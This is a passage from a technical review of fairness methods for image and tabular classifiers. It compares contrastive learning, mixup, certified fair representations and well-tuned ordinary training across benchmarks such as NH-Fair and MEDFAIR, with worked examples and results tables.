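On the tweets, the probe identified the dialect 54.2% of the time from the overall contrastive features and every time from the gated model's features, yet the gated model had the smaller gap. On the professions, the overall contrastive method had the lowest probe accuracy but the largest gap, slightly larger than with ordinary training. Across the methods, the correlation between the fairness of the features and the fairness of the predictions was 0.072 on the tweets and −0.222 on the professions.

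These correlations are less precise than they look. Shen and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the five runs of each method and drew 20,000 samples from each of five families of methods. The extra samples add no evidence, and the result depends heavily on which methods they included. The gated model, for example, is designed to combine maximum group information with fair predictions. The table does show that a developer can shrink the gap while leaving group information in the features, and that removing much of this information doesn't always shrink the gap.

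Theory gives two reasons why features with less group information may not give equal outcomes. First, the probe measured group information in general, whereas the gap depends on group information among people with the same label. Second, when groups are roughly equal in size, a probe accuracy of 76% still allows some classifier to have a demographic parity gap of about 52 points. An ordinary classifier for professions uses only a few directions in the features, so its gap could be anywhere below that, and removing group information from the other directions would not change it.

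Mixing groups within each label did worse on the tweets than mixing them overall. The theory doesn't explain this, because mixing within each label aims for the condition that gives equalized odds. The loss may have failed to produce that condition.

Their earlier paper used only linear probes, which left open whether the overall contrastive method's low probe accuracy would hold up against a stronger, neural probe. In this experiment it did, on both tasks. On features from ordinary training, neural probes were more accurate than a linear probe by about two to three points on the tweets and about one point on the professions.

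### Separation between groups and the makeup of the training data

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) found a clearer link between features and a different outcome, the change in a group's accuracy when it makes up more of the training data. Sometimes accuracy rises for that group and sometimes it doesn't change. Their explanation is that the group's share matters when the model represents the groups differently among examples with the same label.

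Researchers started from models already trained on images of digits, chest X-rays, skin images or online comments. For each attribute, they retrained the last layer on training sets of a fixed size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. Some groups' accuracy hardly changed. The chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the retraining data included any. But the skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the retraining data included none of them.

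The separation between the groups consistently predicted these differences, but a group's share of the original training data, its balance of labels and the model's initial performance on it did not. The correlation also appeared when the researchers retrained whole networks or trained them from scratch, with coefficients between 0.33 and 0.93.

A theorem supports part of the explanation. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest total variation distance between the two groups' features among examples with the same label. If two classifiers use the same fixed features, their accuracies on a group differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ plus the difference in their overall accuracies. So when the groups' features overlap almost completely within each label, training a classifier on these features with a different mix of data can't change one group's accuracy much more than it changes overall accuracy.

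In two large radiology models, balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, but balancing by imaging procedure or view raised average subgroup accuracy by about three points. The study suggests that when features separate groups less within each label, a group's accuracy depends less on its share of the data. The direct test of this was small. A penalty during the first stage of training reduced separation by about 13%, and the average change in accuracy as a group's share rose from 0% to 100% fell from about one point to zero. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. They measured how much accuracy depended on the mix of training data, and a model whose accuracy doesn't depend on the mix can still be more accurate for one group than another.

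### Conditional guarantees and certificates

Supporters of fair representations have replies to several of these objections. To target equalized odds, they can aim for features that are independent of group given the label, as FSCL and the within-label contrastive loss do. Jovanović and colleagues point out that equalized odds is demographic parity measured separately within each label, so guarantees for one carry over to the other.

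With an ordinary neural encoder, nobody can find the best possible group predictor, because that requires knowing how likely each group is to produce every possible vector. FARE avoids this problem of weak probes by limiting the number of possible representations. It uses a decision tree to sort people into $k$ cells and gives everyone in a cell the same representation.

The best group predictor then just guesses whichever group is more likely to fall into each cell. Suppose there are three cells, which contain 50%, 30% and 20% of group 0 and 40%, 30% and 30% of group 1. The best balanced accuracy is

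$$\tfrac12\,(0.5+0.3+0.3) = 0.55$$

so no classifier built on these cells can have a demographic parity gap above 10 points. Because the percentages come from a sample, FARE replaces 0.55 with an upper confidence limit. If the limit were 0.58, the certificate would be 16 points.

The certificate covers every classifier that a user, even a malicious one, could build from the cells, and it needs no assumption about the shape of the data. On real datasets, Jovanović and colleagues report certified bounds that are sometimes lower than the gaps measured for earlier methods, which have no guarantee. They describe their method's trade-off between accuracy and fairness as comparable to that of those methods.

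The sample must still come from the population in which the classifier will run, so the impossibility result applies to FARE too. But to check a new population, the developer only has to count how many people from each group fall into each cell, without retraining anything. The same counting would work for a contrastive encoder if the developer rounded its vectors to a fixed set of reference points and gave users only the rounded versions, though users would lose the detail that rounding removed.

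Kong, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes*, prove a different kind of guarantee for attributes such as exact age. They measure the distance between the distribution of features at each age and the distribution for everyone, and average it over ages. A small average distance limits the average difference between the mean prediction at each age and the overall mean prediction.

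Their guarantee applies to a chosen class of classifiers. For example, if the score changes by at most $L$ when the features move by one unit, the groups' average scores differ by at most $L$ times the distance between their feature distributions. With a distance of 0.02 and $L = 3$, the difference is at most 0.06. The limit on $L$ matters because standard scaling can make $L$ much larger. If a feature has a standard deviation of 0.01, scaling multiplies it by 100, so a classifier with $L = 1$ on the scaled features can have $L = 100$ on the originals. The bound is then 2, which is uninformative because scores between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1.

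## How both methods compare with well-tuned ordinary training

Most of the gains described so far come from studies that compared their own new method with ordinary training. If the researchers tuned their method more carefully than the baseline, part of the gain comes from the tuning. Tan and colleagues designed their benchmark, NH-Fair, to avoid this problem by tuning ordinary training as thoroughly as the fairness methods. They then checked which methods made results more equal across groups without making any group worse off.

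### Seven datasets and 13 methods

Three of the seven datasets are CelebA (predicting wavy hair), UTKFace and Waterbirds. The other four are:

- FairFace has about 100,000 faces. The model predicts which of seven ethnic categories a person belongs to, and the comparison is between the sexes.
- Facet has about 30,000 pictures of people. The model predicts whether the face is visible, again with sex as the sensitive attribute.
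- HAM10000 has about 10,000 magnified images of skin lesions. The model predicts whether a lesion is malignant, and the comparison is between patients under 60 and older ones.
- Fitz17k has about 17,000 photographs of skin conditions. The model again predicts malignancy, and the comparison is between lighter and darker skin.

About 14% of the cases in the two skin datasets are malignant, so a classifier that always predicted "benign" would have high accuracy. Tan and colleagues therefore report AUC for these datasets.

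One study compared 13 methods with ordinary training. For each method on each dataset, it tried 100 to 200 combinations of settings, including the learning rate, the weight decay and the optimizer (the rule for updating the network's weights). Every model was a ResNet-18 that started from weights pretrained on ImageNet and trained for up to 100 passes through the training data with a batch size of 256. The study ran the chosen settings five times, and the project took more than 10,000 hours on high-end graphics processors.

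Their version of mixup blends people from different groups, so it is neither plain mixup nor Fair Mixup. They don't say whether the two people in each blend must have the same label. If the labels can differ, the blends still link group and label. In the invented wavy-hair data, where half the women and a fifth of the men have wavy hair, a blend that is 70% woman has an average label of $0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.41$, compared with 0.29 for a blend that is 30% woman.

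FSCL's encoder was trained for 60 passes and its classifier for 40. The search could also turn on equal weighting of subgroups, which makes FSCL into FSCL+, so the results labelled FSCL may come from either version. Mixup took as long per round as ordinary training, and FSCL took about 6% longer.

### Choosing a model that harms no group

Each search produces many models, and the choice among them affects the result. Tan and colleagues first choose an ordinary model as the baseline. They take the best accuracy that any ordinary model reached for each group, call that pair of numbers the utopia point, and choose the ordinary model closest to it.

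Suppose three ordinary models have accuracies of 84% for women and 90% for men, 82% and 92%, and 85% and 88%. The utopia point is 85% and 92%. The first model is $\sqrt{1^2+2^2} \approx 2.2$ points away from it, and the others are 3 and 4 points away, so the first model becomes the baseline.

They then compare each model trained with a fairness method to this baseline, one group at a time. The table shows four invented candidates.

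| Model | Women | Men | Accuracy gap | Change from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84 | 90 | 6 | |
| P | 84.5 | 90.5 | 6 | Both groups gain |
| Q | 86 | 88 | 2 | Women gain, men lose |
| R | 82 | 82.5 | 0.5 | Both groups lose |
| S | 83 | 92 | 9 | Women lose, men gain |

The rule picks P, although Q and R have smaller accuracy gaps. If several models improved both groups, it would pick the one with the smallest gap. Without P it would pick Q, and without P and Q it would pick R. Among models like R, it picks the one closest to the baseline rather than the one with the smallest gap, because a model that guessed at random would have almost no gap. It never picks a model like S.

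This protects against levelling down, but P's gap is no smaller than the baseline's. The rule also uses only each group's accuracy or AUC, not the equalized odds gap.

### Results for mixup and FSCL

The table shows averages over five runs. Performance is measured as accuracy for CelebA and Waterbirds and as AUC for the two skin datasets. The last column is the equalized odds gap in percentage points, where lower is fairer.

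| Dataset | Method | Everyone | Worse-off group | Better-off group | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Ordinary | 86.6 | 83.8 | 90.5 | 18.1 |
| | Mixup | 85.6 | 82.7 | 89.6 | 12.9 |
| | FSCL | 85.6 | 82.6 | 89.9 | 14.6 |
| HAM10000 | Ordinary | 88.4 | 84.7 | 88.8 | 11.8 |
| | Mixup | 86.5 | 82.3 | 86.5 | 8.9 |
| | FSCL | 89.4 | 85.9 | 89.6 | 15.4 |
| Fitz17k | Ordinary | 89.7 | 88.4 | 91.3 | 5.1 |
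| | Mixup | 90.6 | 89.4 | 91.8 | 3.8 |
| | FSCL | 90.7 | 89.8 | 92.0 | 2.6 |
| Waterbirds | Ordinary | 85.6 | 84.2 | 87.1 | 33.5 |
| | Mixup | 87.7 | 86.0 | 89.4 | 18.6 |
| | FSCL | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.4 | 10.0 |

(For ordinary training on HAM10000, Tan and colleagues print a gap of 11.8 in one table and 13.2 in another. The first comes with a standard deviation.)

On CelebA, both methods cut the equalized odds gap but lowered accuracy for women and for men. The accuracy gap between the sexes grew slightly, from 6.8 points to 6.9 with mixup and 7.4 with FSCL. Judged by group accuracy, both methods level down. The differences are several times larger than chance variation between runs.

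Accuracy could still have improved for a subgroup. About 14% of the men in CelebA have wavy hair. If a method correctly identified 10 percentage points more of them but wrongly labeled 2.7 points more of the other men as wavy-haired, men's overall accuracy would fall by 0.9 points, as it did with mixup. The method would still have helped the wavy-haired men, who are probably the subgroup for which the ordinary classifier is least accurate. Tan and colleagues don't report accuracy by subgroup, so we can't tell whether this happened.

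The older gap penalty did better than either method on this task. Its overall accuracy was also 85.6%, but its equalized odds gap was 6.1 points and its worst-group accuracy was 83.2%. The gap varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 5.8 points). Tan and colleagues did not test Fair Mixup, so the evidence that it improves on this penalty comes mainly from the original experiments.

On HAM10000, how each method compares with ordinary training depends on the measure. Mixup reduced the equalized odds gap by about 3 points, which is within the variation between runs, but lowered AUC by more than 2 points for both age groups. FSCL raised AUC for both groups but had a larger equalized odds gap than ordinary training.

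Among the medical datasets, the results are best on Fitz17k, where mixup and FSCL each raised AUC for both groups and reduced the gap. The gains are small, however, and changing the optimizer helped the worse-off group more. Ordinary training with AdamW, which was not part of the main search, gave that group an AUC of 90.5%, compared with 89.4% for mixup and 89.8% for FSCL.

On the other three datasets, ordinary training already had equalized odds gaps below 4 points, and neither method changed them by much more than a point. On FairFace both methods lowered accuracy by about 1.4 points.

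### How often both groups gained

On test data, FSCL improved results for both groups on four of the seven datasets, and mixup did so on three (Facet, Fitz17k and Waterbirds). Group DRO did so on one dataset, and the gap penalty on none.

RandAugment improved results for both groups on all seven. It applies a random selection of standard image changes, such as rotations and shifts, and uses no group labels. Tan and colleagues left out its colour changes because skin type was one of the sensitive attributes. They recommend trying augmentation before specialised fairness methods.

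RandAugment mostly improves accuracy. It narrowed the accuracy gap between groups only on Facet and Fitz17k, and on CelebA its equalized odds gap was 18.3 points, slightly larger than with ordinary training. A developer who wants better predictions for everyone has good reason to use RandAugment, but it leaves most of the inequality between groups in place.

Luck can account for some of these counts. If a method had no real effect and the two groups' results varied independently, both groups would gain on about one dataset in four. Both would then gain on at least three of seven datasets 24% of the time, on at least four 7% of the time, and on all seven less than 0.01% of the time. The two groups share an encoder, so their results probably rise and fall together, which makes joint gains by chance more common. Even if each dataset had a 50% chance of showing gains for both groups, all seven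 would do so less than 1% of the time.

Validation results were better than test results. FSCL improved both groups on six datasets in validation, and mixup did so on four. The gap was largest for Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only the last layer of an ordinary model on group-balanced data. It improved both groups on all seven datasets in validation but on only two in testing. A search over so many settings will often find one that does well on the validation images by luck.

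### What the rank tests can distinguish

To compare methods across datasets, Tan and colleagues ranked them on each dataset and averaged the ranks. They left out one method that can't handle FairFace's seven categories, so the ranking covers 12 methods and ordinary training. A Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ more than they would if all the methods were equally good. A Nemenyi test then compares pairs of methods. Two of them differ significantly only if their average ranks are further apart than the critical difference

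$$CD = q\,\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

where $k$ is the number of methods, $N$ is the number of datasets and $q$ is a constant from a statistical table. With $k = 13$, $N = 7$ and a 5% significance level, $q$ is about 3.31 and the critical difference is about 6.9 places. The published averages give these ranks for four of the methods, where 1 is best and 13 is worst.

| Method | Average rank, equalized odds | Average rank, worst-group accuracy or AUC |
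|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Mixup | 4.3 | 8.0 |
| FSCL | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| RandAugment | 6.6 | 3.3 |

No two methods in the table differ by as much as 6.9 places in average rank on either measure, so even MCDP, a fairness penalty with the best average rank for equalized odds (2.6), isn't significantly better than ordinary training.

The test is weak with so few datasets, because a method would have to rank about seven places above its rival on average for the difference to be significant. It can detect a very poor method, such as training a separate classifier for each group, which ranked 11.9 for equalized odds. But the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that mixup or FSCL performs the same as ordinary training. The test also ignores the size of the differences. On CelebA, mixup clearly affects both the equalized odds gap and accuracy.

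The ranks are consistent with the individual results. Mixup ranked third for equalized odds and in the bottom half for worst-group performance, which suggests that some of its smaller gaps between groups come from levelling down. FSCL ranked above ordinary training on both measures.

### Why Waterbirds is an easy test

On Waterbirds, mixup cut the equalized odds gap by 15 points and FSCL cut it by 23, and both raised accuracy. Neither method came close to those results on data about people. Tan and colleagues suggest that a misleading background is easier to overcome than the subtle and persistent differences between demographic groups.

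Much of this comes from how the dataset is built. A classifier that used only the background would be right 95% of the time in training and 50% of the time in testing, so ignoring the background improves both accuracy and fairness. In CelebA's test pictures, sex and wavy hair are still correlated, so a model that ignores sex loses some accuracy.

Ordinary training also has more room for improvement on Waterbirds. When Tan and colleagues replaced ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50, still using ordinary training, the equalized odds gap fell from 33.5 points to 19.5 and accuracy rose from 85.6% to 90.3%. The change reduced the gap by nearly the same amount as mixup and raised accuracy more. On CelebA, it made the gap slightly larger.

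Ordinary training on Waterbirds also improved with 128 pictures per batch instead of 256. It reached 88.1% accuracy and 87.0% worst-group accuracy, higher than mixup or FSCL at the standard batch size. Those two methods might also have improved with smaller batches. But the search did not cover batch size, so the ordinary baseline on this dataset was not as well tuned as it could have been.

A gain on Waterbirds is therefore evidence that a method can handle a misleading clue that disappears at test time, but only weak evidence about gaps between groups of people. UOW, for example, raised accuracy on Waterbirds but lowered it on both CelebA tasks. Waterbirds results can also be unstable. The 2026 re-run of FSCL+ found no improvement there, while Tan and colleagues found a large one. Tan and colleagues recommend that fairness studies use datasets with socially meaningful groups.

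### CLIP and its debiased versions

CLIP, the model that matches images with text, also learned contrastively, with each image's own caption as the positive and other captions as the negatives. It can classify pictures without further training (zero-shot use). To detect wavy hair, Tan and colleagues compared each photograph with the sentences "A photo of a person with wavy hair" and "A photo of a person with non-wavy hair", and predicted whichever was closer.

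They also tested two ways to remove bias from CLIP. FairerCLIP transforms the image and text representations to make them statistically independent of the sensitive attribute. SFID finds the features that depend on misleading correlations and replaces their values. Validation data was available for tuning both methods.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy gap | Equalized odds gap |
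|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Ordinary training | 86.6 | 83.8 | 6.8 | 18.1 |
| | CLIP | 74.1 | 67.4 | 16.0 | 16.3 |
| | FairerCLIP | 73.8 | 67.3 | 15.6 | 16.2 |
| | SFID | 72.1 | 66.4 | 13.7 | 4.3 |
| Waterbirds | Ordinary training | 85.6 | 84.2 | 2.9 | 33.5 |
| | CLIP | 78.1 | 74.5 | 7.0 | 26.0 |
| | FairerCLIP | 77.8 | 73.5 | 8.6 | 26.8 |
| | SFID | 75.7 | 72.8 | 5.8 | 4.4 |

On CelebA, CLIP's accuracy gap between the sexes was more than twice that of ordinary training. FairerCLIP made almost no difference. SFID nearly removed the equalized odds gap on both datasets, but accuracy fell for both groups, so SFID too levels down when judged by group accuracy.

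CLIP was better than ordinary training at predicting sex on UTKFace, with 96.7% accuracy and a gap of 1.9 points between ethnic groups. Some of its other small gaps mean very little because its predictions were poor. On Facet, its equalized odds gap was 1.3 points, but its accuracy was 33%, about what it would get by answering "visible" for every picture. On HAM10000, its AUC was 52%, barely above guessing. Tan and colleagues also warn that the training data for pretrained models may have included some of the test pictures.

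### What other benchmarks found

For *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) trained more than 7,000 models on ten medical imaging datasets, including chest X-rays and brain scans. Their 11 algorithms included ordinary training, resampling, adversarial methods and EnD, but not mixup or a contrastive loss. No method was significantly better than ordinary training on overall AUC, worst-group AUC or the AUC gap between groups. This was also true on data from another hospital or scanner, where some methods that had ranked above ordinary training fell below it.

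This agrees with NH-Fair. Zong and colleagues suggest that each method targets one source of bias, such as unequal group sizes, while medical data contain several at once. SWAD, which ranked first for overall and worst-group AUC, averages many versions of the network's weights during training and doesn't address groups. Like RandAugment, it is a general improvement in training that helped more than most of the fairness methods.

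The FFB benchmark by Han and colleagues also leaves out mixup and contrastive losses, though it includes the gap penalty. They found that fairness penalties give a controllable trade-off between accuracy and fairness. They also ran ordinary training ten times on each dataset and judged several datasets unsuitable for measuring fairness, because the gap was tiny or varied too much. On the German credit data, the demographic parity gap by age was 12.2 points with a standard deviation of 6.0. Tsai and colleagues' improvement on that dataset, from 4 points to 2, is much smaller than that standard deviation.

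*ABCFair* (2024) compares ten methods on six tabular datasets and no image datasets. It focuses on a different problem, the difficulty of comparing methods that pursue different definitions of fairness. Tan and colleagues criticise it for using fixed settings.

*Change is Hard* (2023) includes mixup in a comparison of methods for data in which some subgroups are rare. On the CivilComments data, worst-subgroup accuracy was 63.2% for ordinary training, 66.1% for mixup and 69.5% for group DRO. Yao and colleagues had found a much larger gain from mixup on that dataset, from 56.0% to 67.2%. The gains differ mostly because ordinary training scored 7 points higher in the later study. Mixup also made the predicted probabilities slightly less accurate, with a calibration error of 9.0% compared with 7.8% for ordinary training.

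In the same table, every figure for LISA is identical to mixup's, including the standard deviations. The two methods pair examples differently and should not produce exactly the same results, so this may be a copying error or a setting that turned LISA into plain mixup. These figures aren't independent evidence about LISA.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models* (2024) compared 13 methods on three image datasets. *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) reports that the methods' performance varied widely and that the 2024 study recommended methods that change the data before training. NH-Fair's results only partly support that recommendation. RandAugment did well, but resampling improved results for both groups on just two of seven datasets.

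More recent benchmarks mostly use tables of personal data. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) tests four ways of altering training data on five tabular datasets and plots how accuracy and fairness change with the decision threshold. NH-Fair is the only one of these benchmarks known to test FSCL.

### Why results differ between papers

Ordinary training's results depend heavily on its settings, as the Waterbirds experiments showed. Tan and colleagues compared the effects of optimizer, batch size and network depth on five measures for each dataset, and the optimizer had the largest effect in 23 of 35 cases. On CelebA, changing the optimizer from SGD to AdamW widened ordinary training's equalized odds gap from 18.1 to 20.7 points. A study that uses the same optimizer for every method can therefore favour some methods by accident.

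Tuning does not always matter this much. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested 25 combinations of settings for each of two fairness algorithms on synthetic tabular data, and the trade-off between accuracy and fairness changed only slightly. Those algorithms have fewer components than a deep image network, and the experiment kept the fairness constraints fixed.

Papers also differ in how they choose the final model. Zong and colleagues reviewed 17 studies and found that five, including Park and colleagues' paper on FSCL, did not explain how they chose it. Another study reported the best test result for each measure separately, so there may be no single model that achieves all of its results. In Zong and colleagues' own experiments, choosing ordinary models by worst-group AUC instead of overall AUC significantly improved worst-group AUC without a significant loss in overall AUC.

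Tan and colleagues saw similar effects on HAM10000, where picking the ordinary model with the highest overall AUC left a gap of 5.3 points between age groups, while picking the one nearest the utopia point left 4.1. They never select a fairness method's model for its equalized odds gap, so NH-Fair may understate how far FSCL and mixup can reduce that gap when a developer accepts some loss of accuracy.

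The two studies also differed in starting weights, training length and tasks. Tan and colleagues started their FSCL encoders from ImageNet weights and trained them for 60 passes through the data, while Park and colleagues trained for 100. Tan and colleagues found that ImageNet weights raised overall performance, particularly on the small Fitz17k and Waterbirds datasets, but did not consistently narrow gaps between groups. Park and colleagues predicted attributes such as attractiveness rather than wavy hair. These differences could help explain why FSCL+ cut the gap by about three quarters in the original study, while FSCL cut it by about a fifth in NH-Fair.

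The last reason is the choice of measure. Two papers that use different measures could test identical models and disagree about whether the method worked. Mixup on CelebA improved on ordinary training in equalized odds but not in worst-group performance, while FSCL on HAM10000 improved worst-group performance but not equalized odds. AUC depends on how the model ranks patients, whereas equalized odds depends on decisions at one threshold, so a model can improve on one while getting worse on the other.
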